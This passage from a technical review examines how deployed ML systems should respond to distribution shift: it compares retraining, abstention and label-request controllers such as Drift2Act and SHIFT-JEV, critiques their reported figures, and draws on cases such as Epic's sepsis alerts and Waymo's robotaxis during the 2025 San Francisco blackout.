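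UPF had the lowest cost, averaged over a range of values of $\alpha$, on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, about flight delays, an earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better. The table gives results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall.

| Method | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Total cost | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
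| Retrain after each shift alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The shift detector retrains equally often at both retraining costs because it ignores them. UPF adjusts to the cost, but when the cost is low it retrains less than half as often as it should. UPF's lead over CARA at the high retraining cost may not be real. Neither CARA nor perfect foresight retrained in that setting, so their total costs should be identical, but the reported figures differ by 0.10.

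### Updating within a budget

Some systems have a fixed allowance for updates instead of a price. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, keep a running debt $Q$, which rises by the cost of each update, falls by the allowance $\bar\lambda$ at every step, and never goes below zero. If an update costs 1, the model updates when

$$V \times \text{estimated gain} \ > \ Q + \tfrac{1}{2} - \bar\lambda,$$

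where $V$ sets how much accuracy matters relative to the budget. With an allowance of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.4 when there is no debt. One update raises it to 1.3, and it takes nine steps without an update to come back down. The estimated gain is a weighted sum of two numbers: how far the current loss is above the lowest so far, and how much it has risen since the last step.

The theorem shows that any average overspend shrinks to zero over time, but it assumes a perfect estimate of the gain. An estimate with an upper limit is enough for this result, because a large enough accumulated overspend then always blocks further updates, which keeps the total bounded.

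Piaseczny and colleagues tested the rule on pictures in several styles (PACS) and on digits from several sources, allowing updates on 10% of steps. The table compares the rule's average accuracy with that of the best of four simpler policies, such as updating at regular intervals.

| How the data changed | Pictures: RCCDA | Best other | Digits: RCCDA | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden bursts | 72.8% | 67.4% | 77.6% | 71.9% |
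| Random spikes | 73.0% | 60.8% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Slow waves | 67.0% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| One gradual change | 72.0% | 71.7% | 74.6% | 73.3% |

Timing mattered most when the data changed abruptly. RCCDA's accuracy had standard deviations of 4 to 11 points, so the smallest differences mean little. The changes, which Piaseczny and colleagues call concept drift, are closer to covariate shift, because a sketch of a dog has the same correct label as a photograph of one. The rule also needs labels at every step to calculate the loss, and the budget doesn't account for obtaining them.

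### Updating a policy that acts

Updating an agent can undo safe behaviour it has already learned. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by limiting how far each parameter can move. The method starts with a safe policy and a list of the actions that could lead to danger in each state. It then calculates a range for every parameter such that any policy within the ranges still chooses a safe action in every listed state. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after each step the algorithm moves any parameter outside its range back to the edge.

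SafeAdapt was tested on Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes. The holes were moved for the new task, and agents retrained with each of three methods reached the goal there every time. Back on the original layout, ordinary retraining left 10% of journeys safe on average, and a method that penalizes changes to important parameters left 60%. With SafeAdapt, all journeys were safe. On larger grids, SafeAdapt remained safe on the original layout but did slightly worse on the new one.

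The guarantee covers only the old lake, so if a shift moves the holes and the agent will never return to the old layout, the guarantee protects against dangers that no longer exist. The method also requires a finite list of states and a complete list of unsafe actions, which are possible to write for a grid but probably not for a busy warehouse.

### Abstaining while waiting for labels

Most of these experiments require the model to answer every input, or the agent to keep acting. They therefore compare an adapted model with a stale one, but never with a stale model that abstains until labels arrive.

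Rejecting the affected inputs until retraining can be much better than updating at once or continuing to answer everything. In the earlier case, a fifth of new patches show a harmless tissue that the detector nearly always mistakes for tumour. With 100 patches a day and ten days until retraining, answering everything produces about 275 errors. If the hospital can recognize the new tissue and reject those patches, the detector makes about 85 errors and rejects 200 patches. If each rejection counts as a fifth of an error, the total is equivalent to 125 errors. The pathologists who read the rejected patches would also provide the labels most needed for retraining. UPF and RCCDA don't allow this plan, because their only options are to update or to continue answering.

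*WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies when an adapting model should use a limited number of labels. *ASPEST* (2023) combines labelling with abstention. People label a few informative inputs from the shifted data, the model learns from them, and it then abstains where its confidence is still low. On several real datasets, this beat methods designed for labelling or abstention alone. But *ASPEST* starts with a batch of inputs that can wait for an answer, so it doesn't show how long a hospital with new patients every day should let its model abstain before retraining it.

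## Experiments on controllers that choose among all the responses

A controller is a policy that chooses among responses such as adapting, asking for labels, retraining and abstaining. It could in principle find a plan like the one above, which rejects the unfamiliar tissue until retraining, without anyone suggesting it. Few such controllers exist. Ramos, Fröhlich and colleagues note in *Drift-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via a Functional Spectral-Newton Method* that many methods handle only isolated parts of the cycle of detecting a shift, adapting to it and continuing to operate.

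### Why the best parts may not make the best whole

Signal processing has studied a similar problem since the 1960s. A radar operator, for example, wants to know whether a target is present and, if so, where it is. Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Joint Detection and Estimation*, point out that using the best detector and then the best estimator may not be the best combination.

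Suppose two kinds of faint echo are equally good evidence of a target. Each appears in 10% of scans with a target and 2% of scans without one, but one kind locates the target to within 10 metres and the other to within a kilometre. If the limit on false alarms allows a response to only one kind, designing the detector separately gives no basis for choosing between them, while a joint design selects the more precise one.

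One version of the radar problem minimizes the estimation error while capping both false alarms and misses. Some pairs of caps are impossible to meet, because no procedure can miss fewer targets than the best pure detector with the same false alarm rate. A risk cap and a coverage floor can conflict in the same way. Reinhard and colleagues also design procedures for distributions that are only partly known. They look for the worst case separately for the estimation error and for the error probabilities, since different distributions may be worst for each. A hospital has the same difficulty if one shift would most increase its errors and a different shift would most reduce its coverage.

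### The joint problem

Suppose the tumour detector receives one patch at each step. The hospital can't observe the type of shift, only monitors, such as the distance between new and old features, and labels it requested some time ago. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system with seven actions, whose costs are in arbitrary units: do nothing (0), recalibrate (0.2), abstain (0.3), adapt at test time (1), roll back to an earlier version of the model (1.5), retrain (12), and request labels (0.05 per label).

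With the coverage floor that they describe in an appendix, the full problem is roughly

$$\min_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g_t\,\ell_t + \lambda\, c(a_t)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \text{selective risk}_t \le \alpha, \qquad \text{coverage}_t \ge \beta, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t \le B.$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 if the detector answers and 0 if it abstains, $\ell_t$ is 1 if its answer is wrong, and $c(a_t)$ is the cost of the action at step $t$. The weight $\lambda$ converts that cost into errors. The hospital requests $k_t$ labels at step $t$ and can request at most $B$ in total. It has to wait 800 steps between retrainings and 400 between rollbacks.

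Each response changes what the others can achieve. Adapting the model changes its error rate, so evidence about the old version can't certify the new one. Labels used to retrain the model can't also be used to test it fairly. Pathologists who read rejected patches produce new labels, but mostly for difficult patches, so estimates from these labels would overstate the detector's overall error rate.

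### Planning with an unknown shift

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the state, so it plans from a belief, which gives a probability to every possible state. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) extends the belief to cover an unknown shift as well. The paper's example is a delivery rover that learned its policy in a city with mild weather and now works somewhere with different friction and visibility.

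The model is causal because it gives each variable its own rule for how it depends on the others, so a shift can change one rule and leave the rest alone. A matrix describes the change. If the rover's model expects dry ground 80% of the time and the shift turns half of the dry cases wet, the ground is now dry 40% of the time. Let $s$ be the state and $\sigma$ the shift. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

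$$b'(s',\sigma) \ \propto\ P(o|s') \sum_s b(s,\sigma)\, P(s'|s,a,\sigma).$$

For each possible shift, the rover predicts the next state and checks the prediction against what it observes. Shifts that predict well gain probability.

A plan has an expected reward for every combination of state and shift. Its value under a belief is the belief-weighted average of those rewards, and the best achievable value is the maximum over plans. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that this maximum is still piecewise linear and convex when the shift is unknown. Many standard POMDP algorithms rely on this property, which does not hold under some other kinds of uncertainty about how the world works.

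This means the standard algorithms can be used, but they may be slow. With seven actions and two possible monitor readings, there are 343 plans for two steps and 823,543 for three. The theory also assumes that the shift stays the same throughout the plan, and it has no risk cap. Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments.

Planning ahead matters most for label requests, which add to losses now and help only later. Suppose a new scanner has changed either the stain or the kinds of tissue in view, with equal probability, and each change needs a different response. The hospital loses 2 units a week with the right response and 10 with the wrong one. It can also take a week to find out which change occurred, losing 11 units that week, one more than with the wrong response. If it looks only one week ahead, it will guess, losing 6 units on average. Over three weeks, it would lose an average of 18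 units by guessing and 15 by finding out first.

### How Drift2Act chooses an action

Drift2Act avoids long plans and picks one action at a time.

1. It compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 reference inputs. The monitors include MMD, a domain classifier, the change in average entropy and the largest change within any subgroup. Another monitor tracks calibration on the cases with labels.
2. It updates a belief over four possibilities: no shift, covariate shift, concept shift, and subgroup shift, which affects only a minority of inputs.
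3. It requests labels for randomly chosen recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the error rate over a window of 1,024 cases. The bound allows for repeated checks, like a confidence sequence.
4. If the bound is at most 20%, the detector may answer, and the controller chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting and requesting labels. Otherwise the detector abstains, and the controller schedules a rollback or, if the last rollback was too recent, retraining.

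The controller updates its belief as the rover does. Suppose it gives no shift a probability of 94% and covariate, concept and subgroup shift 2% each. It then receives a reading that is 20 times as likely under covariate shift as under no shift, and five times as likely under concept or subgroup shift as under no shift. The probability of covariate shift rises to 26%, and a second such reading raises it to about 80%. Only the calibration monitor can respond to pure concept shift, and only once labels arrive.

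To choose an action, the controller looks up each action's expected gain under each kind of shift, averages these gains, weighted by its belief in each kind of shift, and subtracts $\lambda$ times the action's cost. A gain of 1 means that the error rate after 150 steps was 10 percentage points lower than if the system had done nothing.

| Action | Cost | No shift | Covariate | Concept | Subgroup |
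|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Adapt | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Roll back | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Abstain | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Lamaakal and colleagues measured the gains 150 steps later, so the table includes some of the delayed benefit of requesting labels. The table replaces part of the planning that a POMDP would do.

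However, no fixed $\lambda$ makes the controller behave sensibly with this table. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, recalibrating scores above zero even when there is no shift, so the controller always intervenes. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 or more, recalibrating scores higher than adapting under every kind of shift, so the controller never adapts. In the Camelyon17 test, the controller intervened on only about 10% of the steps where the system was already safe, which suggests that it rarely or never adapted the model.

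The gains come from 200 simulated episodes per dataset, so their accuracy depends on the simulations. According to one description, the Camelyon17 simulation represented concept shift by flipping 10% or 20% of labels at random. Retraining cannot teach a model to predict which labels were flipped. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest also estimating gains from past deployments, but a hospital's records would show only the results of the actions it took.

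The order of the emergency responses is also questionable. Rolling back to the earlier version makes sense if a recent update damaged the model, but if a new scanner caused the errors, that version will probably make them too.

### Results on three streams

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on three streams. The first moves between Camelyon17 hospitals and later returns to an earlier one. The second moves between the styles in DomainNet, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. The third adds artificial covariate, concept and subgroup shifts to CIFAR photographs. They defined a violation as a step at which the error rate among the answers exceeds 20%.

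| Method | Camelyon17: cost | Violations | DomainNet: cost | Violations | CIFAR: cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 4.1 | 63 | 2.6 | 52 |
| Abstain at low confidence | 9.8 | 14 | 12.4 | 27 | 8.6 | 19 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 45.0 | 14 | 36.0 | 10 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 64.0 | 6 | 52.0 | 4 |
| Controller without the risk bound | 18.7 | 7 | 22.5 | 11 | 16.8 | 8 |
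| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 29.8 | 1 | 21.2 | 0 |

On these figures, Drift2Act is safer than constant adaptation at less than half the cost. But the figures don't match the published definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of a shift until the error rate is at or below 20%. It should be zero when there are no violations, yet the reported value on Camelyon17 is 62 steps. The costs are also inconsistent. The scheduled method retrains every 1,200 steps at a cost of 12, so its total of 41.5 implies a stream of at least 3,600 steps. Adapting at every step should then cost thousands of units, but the reported cost is 58.

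A more serious problem is that the risk bound, as published, could never fall to 20%, so the detector would have to abstain permanently. The controller requests at most 64 labels per step. Even if all 64 answers are right, the published formula gives a bound of at least 31% at the first step and 45% at the thousandth. The experiments must have used more labels per check or a tighter bound than the paper describes. The ranking of the methods may still be correct, but these results are weak evidence for the design as published.

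### What the risk limit leaves out

Drift2Act's main constraint requires the bound to be at most 20% unless the system is in fallback mode, so a system that always abstains satisfies it. The objective penalizes abstention only lightly, with one step of abstaining carrying the same penalty as requesting six labels. The penalty also doesn't increase as the pathologists' backlog grows. The results don't include coverage, so the lack of violations doesn't show how often the detector made predictions instead of abstaining.

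Certification also takes many labels. If 10% of the sampled answers are wrong, a simple Hoeffding bound needs about 150 labels to certify with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 20%, while the exact binomial bound needs only 50. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among 1,000 checks raises the Hoeffding figure to about 500 labels per check, though successive checks can share labels.

The bound would not respond immediately even if the labels were perfect. Suppose the detector's error rate jumps from 5% to 45%. The average over a 200-case window reaches 20% after 75 new cases, about 34 of them errors. With Drift2Act's 1,024-case window, reaching 20% takes 384 new cases, about 173 of them errors, plus a 50-step delay for the labels. A shorter window responds sooner, but 150 labels would be three quarters of a 200-case window.

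A monitor that uses unlabelled data can respond much faster. In the Camelyon17 test, its alarm came an average of 20 steps after a shift. Drift2Act responds to strong evidence of shift by requesting more labels, but it keeps answering until the bound rises. A hospital could instead abstain as soon as the alarm sounds and resume once it has certified the risk. Pathologists would then read every patch, so labels would be plentiful and wouldn't overrepresent difficult cases. This would waste some of their time after each false alarm, but it would prevent many of the errors made before the bound rises.

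### SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines alarms, abstention and updates for language models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. Each part follows its own rule, and one part's output can change another's settings, but SHIFT-JEV doesn't weigh the responses against each other as Drift2Act does.

For each decision, SHIFT-JEV uses a logistic regression to predict the chance of error from the model's uncertainty, the number of options and a few other signals. For the smaller of the two main models, these signals include whether the decision changes when the options are reordered. SHIFT-JEV trains the regression on ordinary data and two practice datasets that stand in for future shifts, then certifies thresholds with Learn-then-Test. Familiar inputs get the threshold certified on ordinary data, while unfamiliar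 inputs, and all inputs after an alarm, get the stricter of the thresholds certified on the ordinary and practice data.

Saeed and colleagues tested the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. The nine shifted test sets included new topics, different class frequencies and reworded options. With three training runs for each model, this gives 27 tests per method. In the table, a failure is a test in which more than 10% of answers were wrong.

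| Method, 10% target | Small model: coverage | Average risk | Failures | Larger model: coverage | Average risk | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, certified threshold | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal sets with one option | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5.2% | 4 | 60% | 6.2% | 6 |
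| SHIFT-JEV, stricter threshold for all inputs | 33% | 5.8% | 3 | 53% | 3.8% | 2 |

The simpler learned score failed in only 3 to 5 tests, although it ranked the answers within each test set about as well as confidence did. Saeed and colleagues think a confidence threshold doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. A confidence of 60% probably means something different with 77 options than with two. The learned score accounts for the number of options, so one threshold works better across tasks.

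Using a different threshold for unfamiliar inputs hardly helped. At the 10% target, it didn't change the number of failures for either model, because the threshold from the practice data was rarely the stricter one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues found this only after looking at the results, so it needs another test. An earlier design that included unfamiliarity in the risk score did worse. It rated easy but unfamiliar inputs as risky and failed to flag familiar-looking questions that the model got wrong.

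At a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV had no failures, but only because it answered almost nothing. The small model answered none of the shifted inputs, and the larger one answered 1.4%. In most runs, no threshold had few enough errors on the calibration data to pass. In another run, the search stopped at the strictest threshold, although looser ones would have passed.

Both models still answered about 60% of the questions after Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so every answer they gave was wrong.

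SHIFT-JEV's alarm had mixed effects. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the small model exceeded the 10% limit in 98% of simulated streams without the alarm and 44% with it, while the larger model exceeded it in 100% and 84%. On CLINC150, a set of customer requests, the alarm increased the share of streams in which the small model exceeded the limit from 20% to 38%. The stricter threshold cut coverage there from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer.

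Every detector that used confidence or features failed to detect changes in class frequencies (label shift). A chi-squared test on the predicted labels detected 95–99% of them. Drift2Act's four possibilities don't include label shift, and none of its monitors counts predicted labels.

### A gate for updates

When labels arrive from a new source, SHIFT-JEV trains an updated model and compares it with the current one on 80 cases held out of training. It accepts the update only if a sign test gives a p-value below 0.10 and accuracy on earlier data falls by no more than five points. The sign test uses only the cases where exactly one of the two models is right.

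The models went through four stages: banking questions, a control stage with no shift, financial news and customer requests. With the small model, the gate accepted all three useful updates and rejected the control in every run. Final average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best of five other training methods.

Most of that improvement came from the training method. Mixing old examples into the new training data added 4.8 points, and adjusting how much the model could change according to the size of the shift added 3.3. The gate added 1.2 points and helped in two of three runs.

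With the larger model, the gate hurt average accuracy, which ended at 79.9%, compared with 80.3–81.2% for the other methods. The gate rejected the financial news update in every run, although the update raised accuracy on the 80 test cases by 2.5 to 7.5 points. Eighty cases were too few to confirm gains of this size. For example, if the old and updated models differed on 16 cases and the updated model was right on 10 of them, accuracy would rise by five points, but the p-value would be 0.23. With 320 cases and the same proportions, the updated model would be right on 40 of 64, and the p-value would be about 0.03.

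When there isn't enough evidence, this gate keeps the current model, while a risk certificate makes the system abstain. Keeping the current model is safe only if it is still good enough, which it may not be after a shift.

### Choosing when to update a credit model

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) applied a simpler controller to 1.35 million loans. Each year from 2010 to 2018, the controller could do nothing (0), recalibrate (1), retrain (5) or do both (6). It did nothing after a small shift, and after a moderate one it recalibrated only if calibration was poor. After a large shift it always retrained, and it also recalibrated if calibration or AUROC was poor.

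They measured stability as the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. Their selected policy was more stable than retraining every year and reduced the cost from 45 to 12, but it slightly lowered AUROC. A cost of 12 is enough to retrain and recalibrate twice in nine years.

Stability is an odd goal for a lender, because a model that is equally bad every year counts as more stable than one that improves every year. The controller also has no risk cap and can't refer an application to a person.

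The savings would probably be smaller in practice. Rahman and Tabassum built the candidate thresholds from the shifts observed in the same nine years, then chose among 23 distinct policies by their results in those years. A lender in 2010 could not have done either of these things. The controller also uses the outcomes of each year's loans to decide what to do the next year, but borrowers can take several years to repay or default.

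### What combining the responses adds

Lamaakal and colleagues removed one part of Drift2Act at a time. The table shows the number of violations.

| Version | Camelyon17 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0 | 1 |
| Labels requested at a fixed rate | 2 | 3 |
| MMD as the only monitor | 3 | 5 |
| One shift score instead of a belief | 4 | 6 |
| No forced abstention when the bound is too high | 6 | 9 |

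The rule that forces abstention prevented the most violations, but it makes the controller depend on labels. With a budget of 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, violations on Camelyon17 rose from zero to two and recovery took 86 steps instead of 62. Doubling the label delay to 100 steps led to one violation.

The belief over shift types also seems to help, but the experiments lack an important comparison with a simpler controller that abstains whenever the risk bound is too high and retrains when it can, without any belief or gain table. The method that only abstains uses a fixed confidence threshold of 60%, with no certificate. The simpler controller might also have no violations. The rest of the full controller would then be worth having only if it let the detector answer more patches or recover sooner, and a fair comparison would need coverage figures.

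SHIFT-JEV shows more clearly what combining detection with abstention could gain. Always applying the stricter threshold reduced the larger model's coverage on ordinary data from 93% to 85%. With an alarm that reliably signalled when to switch thresholds, the model could keep those eight points until a shift occurred. For the small model, the difference was only one point.

Combining updates with new certificates also helped somewhat. After the final update, Saeed and colleagues used labels from each new source to certify a separate threshold for it. The larger model then answered 67% of customer requests, with 3.5% of its answers wrong, whereas it had answered none under the old threshold. But it still answered no banking questions, and it answered only 7% of the financial news items, with 27% of those answers wrong.

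The update may not fully explain the result on the customer requests. The larger model already got about 86% of them right before any update, and Saeed and colleagues didn't try certifying a new threshold for that version on the same labels.

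## Observations of deployed systems and the people who take over

Records from deployed systems can show how the fallback performs, but they vary widely in quality. Researchers running a prospective study decide what to measure before the cases arrive, while those running a retrospective study work with data that already exist. Incident reports describe single failures, usually ones bad enough to attract attention. Company statements can contain facts that nobody else has, but the company chooses which ones to release.

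### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

Many US hospitals use a model from the medical records company Epic Systems to warn staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model doesn't abstain, but an alert adds to the staff's work much as a rejection does, because a nurse or doctor has to take a closer look at the patient.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined the scores the model had produced at Michigan and other hospitals. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached a fixed threshold, with at most one alert per patient per day.

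| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients who triggered alerts rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many fairly healthy patients were missing. If the only change had been the loss of patients who triggered no alerts, the share would have risen to 14% and alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a sicker or different group of patients.

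Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so these figures can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were severely ill. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment, because many hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis.

The model was also weak before the pandemic. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarizes a retrospective study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case of sepsis. The pause is therefore good evidence that a shift can overload staff, but we can't infer much from it about how a shift affects accuracy.

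### Sharing cases between software and clinicians

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) studied their method CoDoC, which either accepts an AI model's answer for a new scan or defers to a clinician. It uses past cases to learn at which confidence scores the model is more reliable than the clinician.

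CoDoC was tested retrospectively. On UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two radiologists read each scan and a further reading settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems.

These results rely on opinions clinicians had already recorded, so they can't show how the same clinicians would perform if they received only the deferred scans. A new scanner could also change the scores at which the model is more reliable, and CoDoC would then defer the wrong cases.

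MASAI, a prospective randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, tested a related approach in which AI risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan without it, and required 44% fewer readings. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test whether software can safely read mammograms alone.

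### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for some changes in advance. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

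Retraining a tumour detector on image patches from new scanners might fit such a plan. But a manufacturer can list only changes it has thought of, and in 2019 few would have planned for a pandemic. Testing an update also takes time, whereas a hospital can switch off an alert immediately, as Michigan did, without changing the model.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If the software can't confidently determine whether to proceed, the car waits and requests confirmation from a remote agent, who answers but doesn't steer the car. This is in effect abstention, with the remote agent as the fallback.

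On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed account of what followed comes from Waymo (2026), which told the state regulator that some traffic lights were dark by noon but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., its cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

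Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure is for stops, about two per car. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The remainder matches the 63 cars that SFCTA says people had to retrieve. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't measure how often agents answered late.

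Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the problem to a "concentrated spike" in requests for help and a backlog, on a day when its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The timing supports this explanation, because the cars had handled them well earlier in the day. Waymo also has little reason to invent an explanation that faults its own planning.

However, the power cut also affected cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). From the street, a car that can't reach an agent looks the same as one waiting for a reply. Waymo doesn't mention lost connections in its filing, or give the number of requests or the response times. Overload is therefore the most likely explanation, but outsiders can't check how much of the delay it caused.

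The consequences are better documented. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These reports describe the problem raised earlier, that abstaining can mean nobody acts.

Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that agents may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if they handle each car as a separate case. Waiting cars may even have added to the backlog by holding up others.

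### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

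The second change raises coverage by having cars proceed without confirmation in situations where they used to request it. This may be sensible. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation rule out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and knowing that a whole district has lost power removes some of the uncertainty. But Waymo hasn't published error rates for crossings with and without confirmation, so outsiders can't tell how much confirmation improved safety.

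The change also applies only to blackouts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the company also issued a recall that month, through a software update, because of problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. A company can write a rule for each kind of shift after it happens, but the fallback has to handle the first occurrence.

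### When rejections exceed capacity

Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases an hour and its reviewers can handle 50. On familiar data, it rejects 2% of cases, or 20 an hour. If rejections were independent, the hourly count would have a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the reviewers would practically never receive more than 50. A shift breaks this independence because one cause, such as a blackout or a new scanner, affects many cases at once.

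If the rejection rate rises to 20%, the reviewers receive 200 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 150 an hour. After one hour, a newly rejected case waits three hours. After eight hours, 1,200 cases are waiting, and a new one waits 24 hours.

The backlog also outlasts the distribution shift. If the rejection rate returns to 2% after one hour, the reviewers have time for only 30 old cases an hour, so they need five hours to catch up.

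Delays begin even before the reviewers reach their limit. Suppose the team works like one fast reviewer, with $\lambda$ cases arriving at random each hour and review times that follow an exponential distribution. The average time from rejection to decision is then

$$\frac{60}{50-\lambda} \ \text{minutes}.$$

| Rejection rate | Cases per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 2 minutes |
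| 4% | 40 | 6 minutes |
| 4.5% | 45 | 12 minutes |
| 4.9% | 49 | 1 hour |
| 5% or more | 50 or more | Grows without limit |

The reviewers' capacity therefore sets a minimum coverage of just over 95%. To meet that minimum during the shift, the system would have to answer about 150 cases an hour that it would otherwise reject. If 30% of those answers were wrong, there would be 45 more errors an hour. The alternatives are to bring in more reviewers, review the most urgent cases first, or stop accepting cases, as Waymo did when it suspended its service.

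The rejection rate can provide an early warning of a shift without any labels. If reviewers usually receive one rejected case every three minutes, receiving ten in that time would be overwhelming evidence of a change. This warning doesn't work when a shift makes the model wrongly confident.

### When the fallback is wrong

Quick answers from the fallback can be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on. According to an incident report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the agent wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, but there was no crash.

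The car had correctly stopped and requested human input, so counting only its mistakes would miss the cause. The system's overall error rate also depends on the fallback. If a model answers 80% of cases with a 2% error rate and reviewers get 10% of the rest wrong, the overall error rate is 3.6%, and more than half of the errors come from the reviewers.

Distance and driving experience are obvious possible explanations for remote agents' mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters to seven companies, found that half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Their connection delay is 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the US. But the agent in the school bus case was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain that mistake.

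### Experiments with tired experts

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for rejection. When a person handles the rejected case, much of that penalty comes from the person's chance of error, which can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

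If the only goal is accuracy, the system should defer input $x$ at time $t$ when

$$P_t(\text{expert is right}\,|\,x) \ \ge \ \max_y P(y|x).$$

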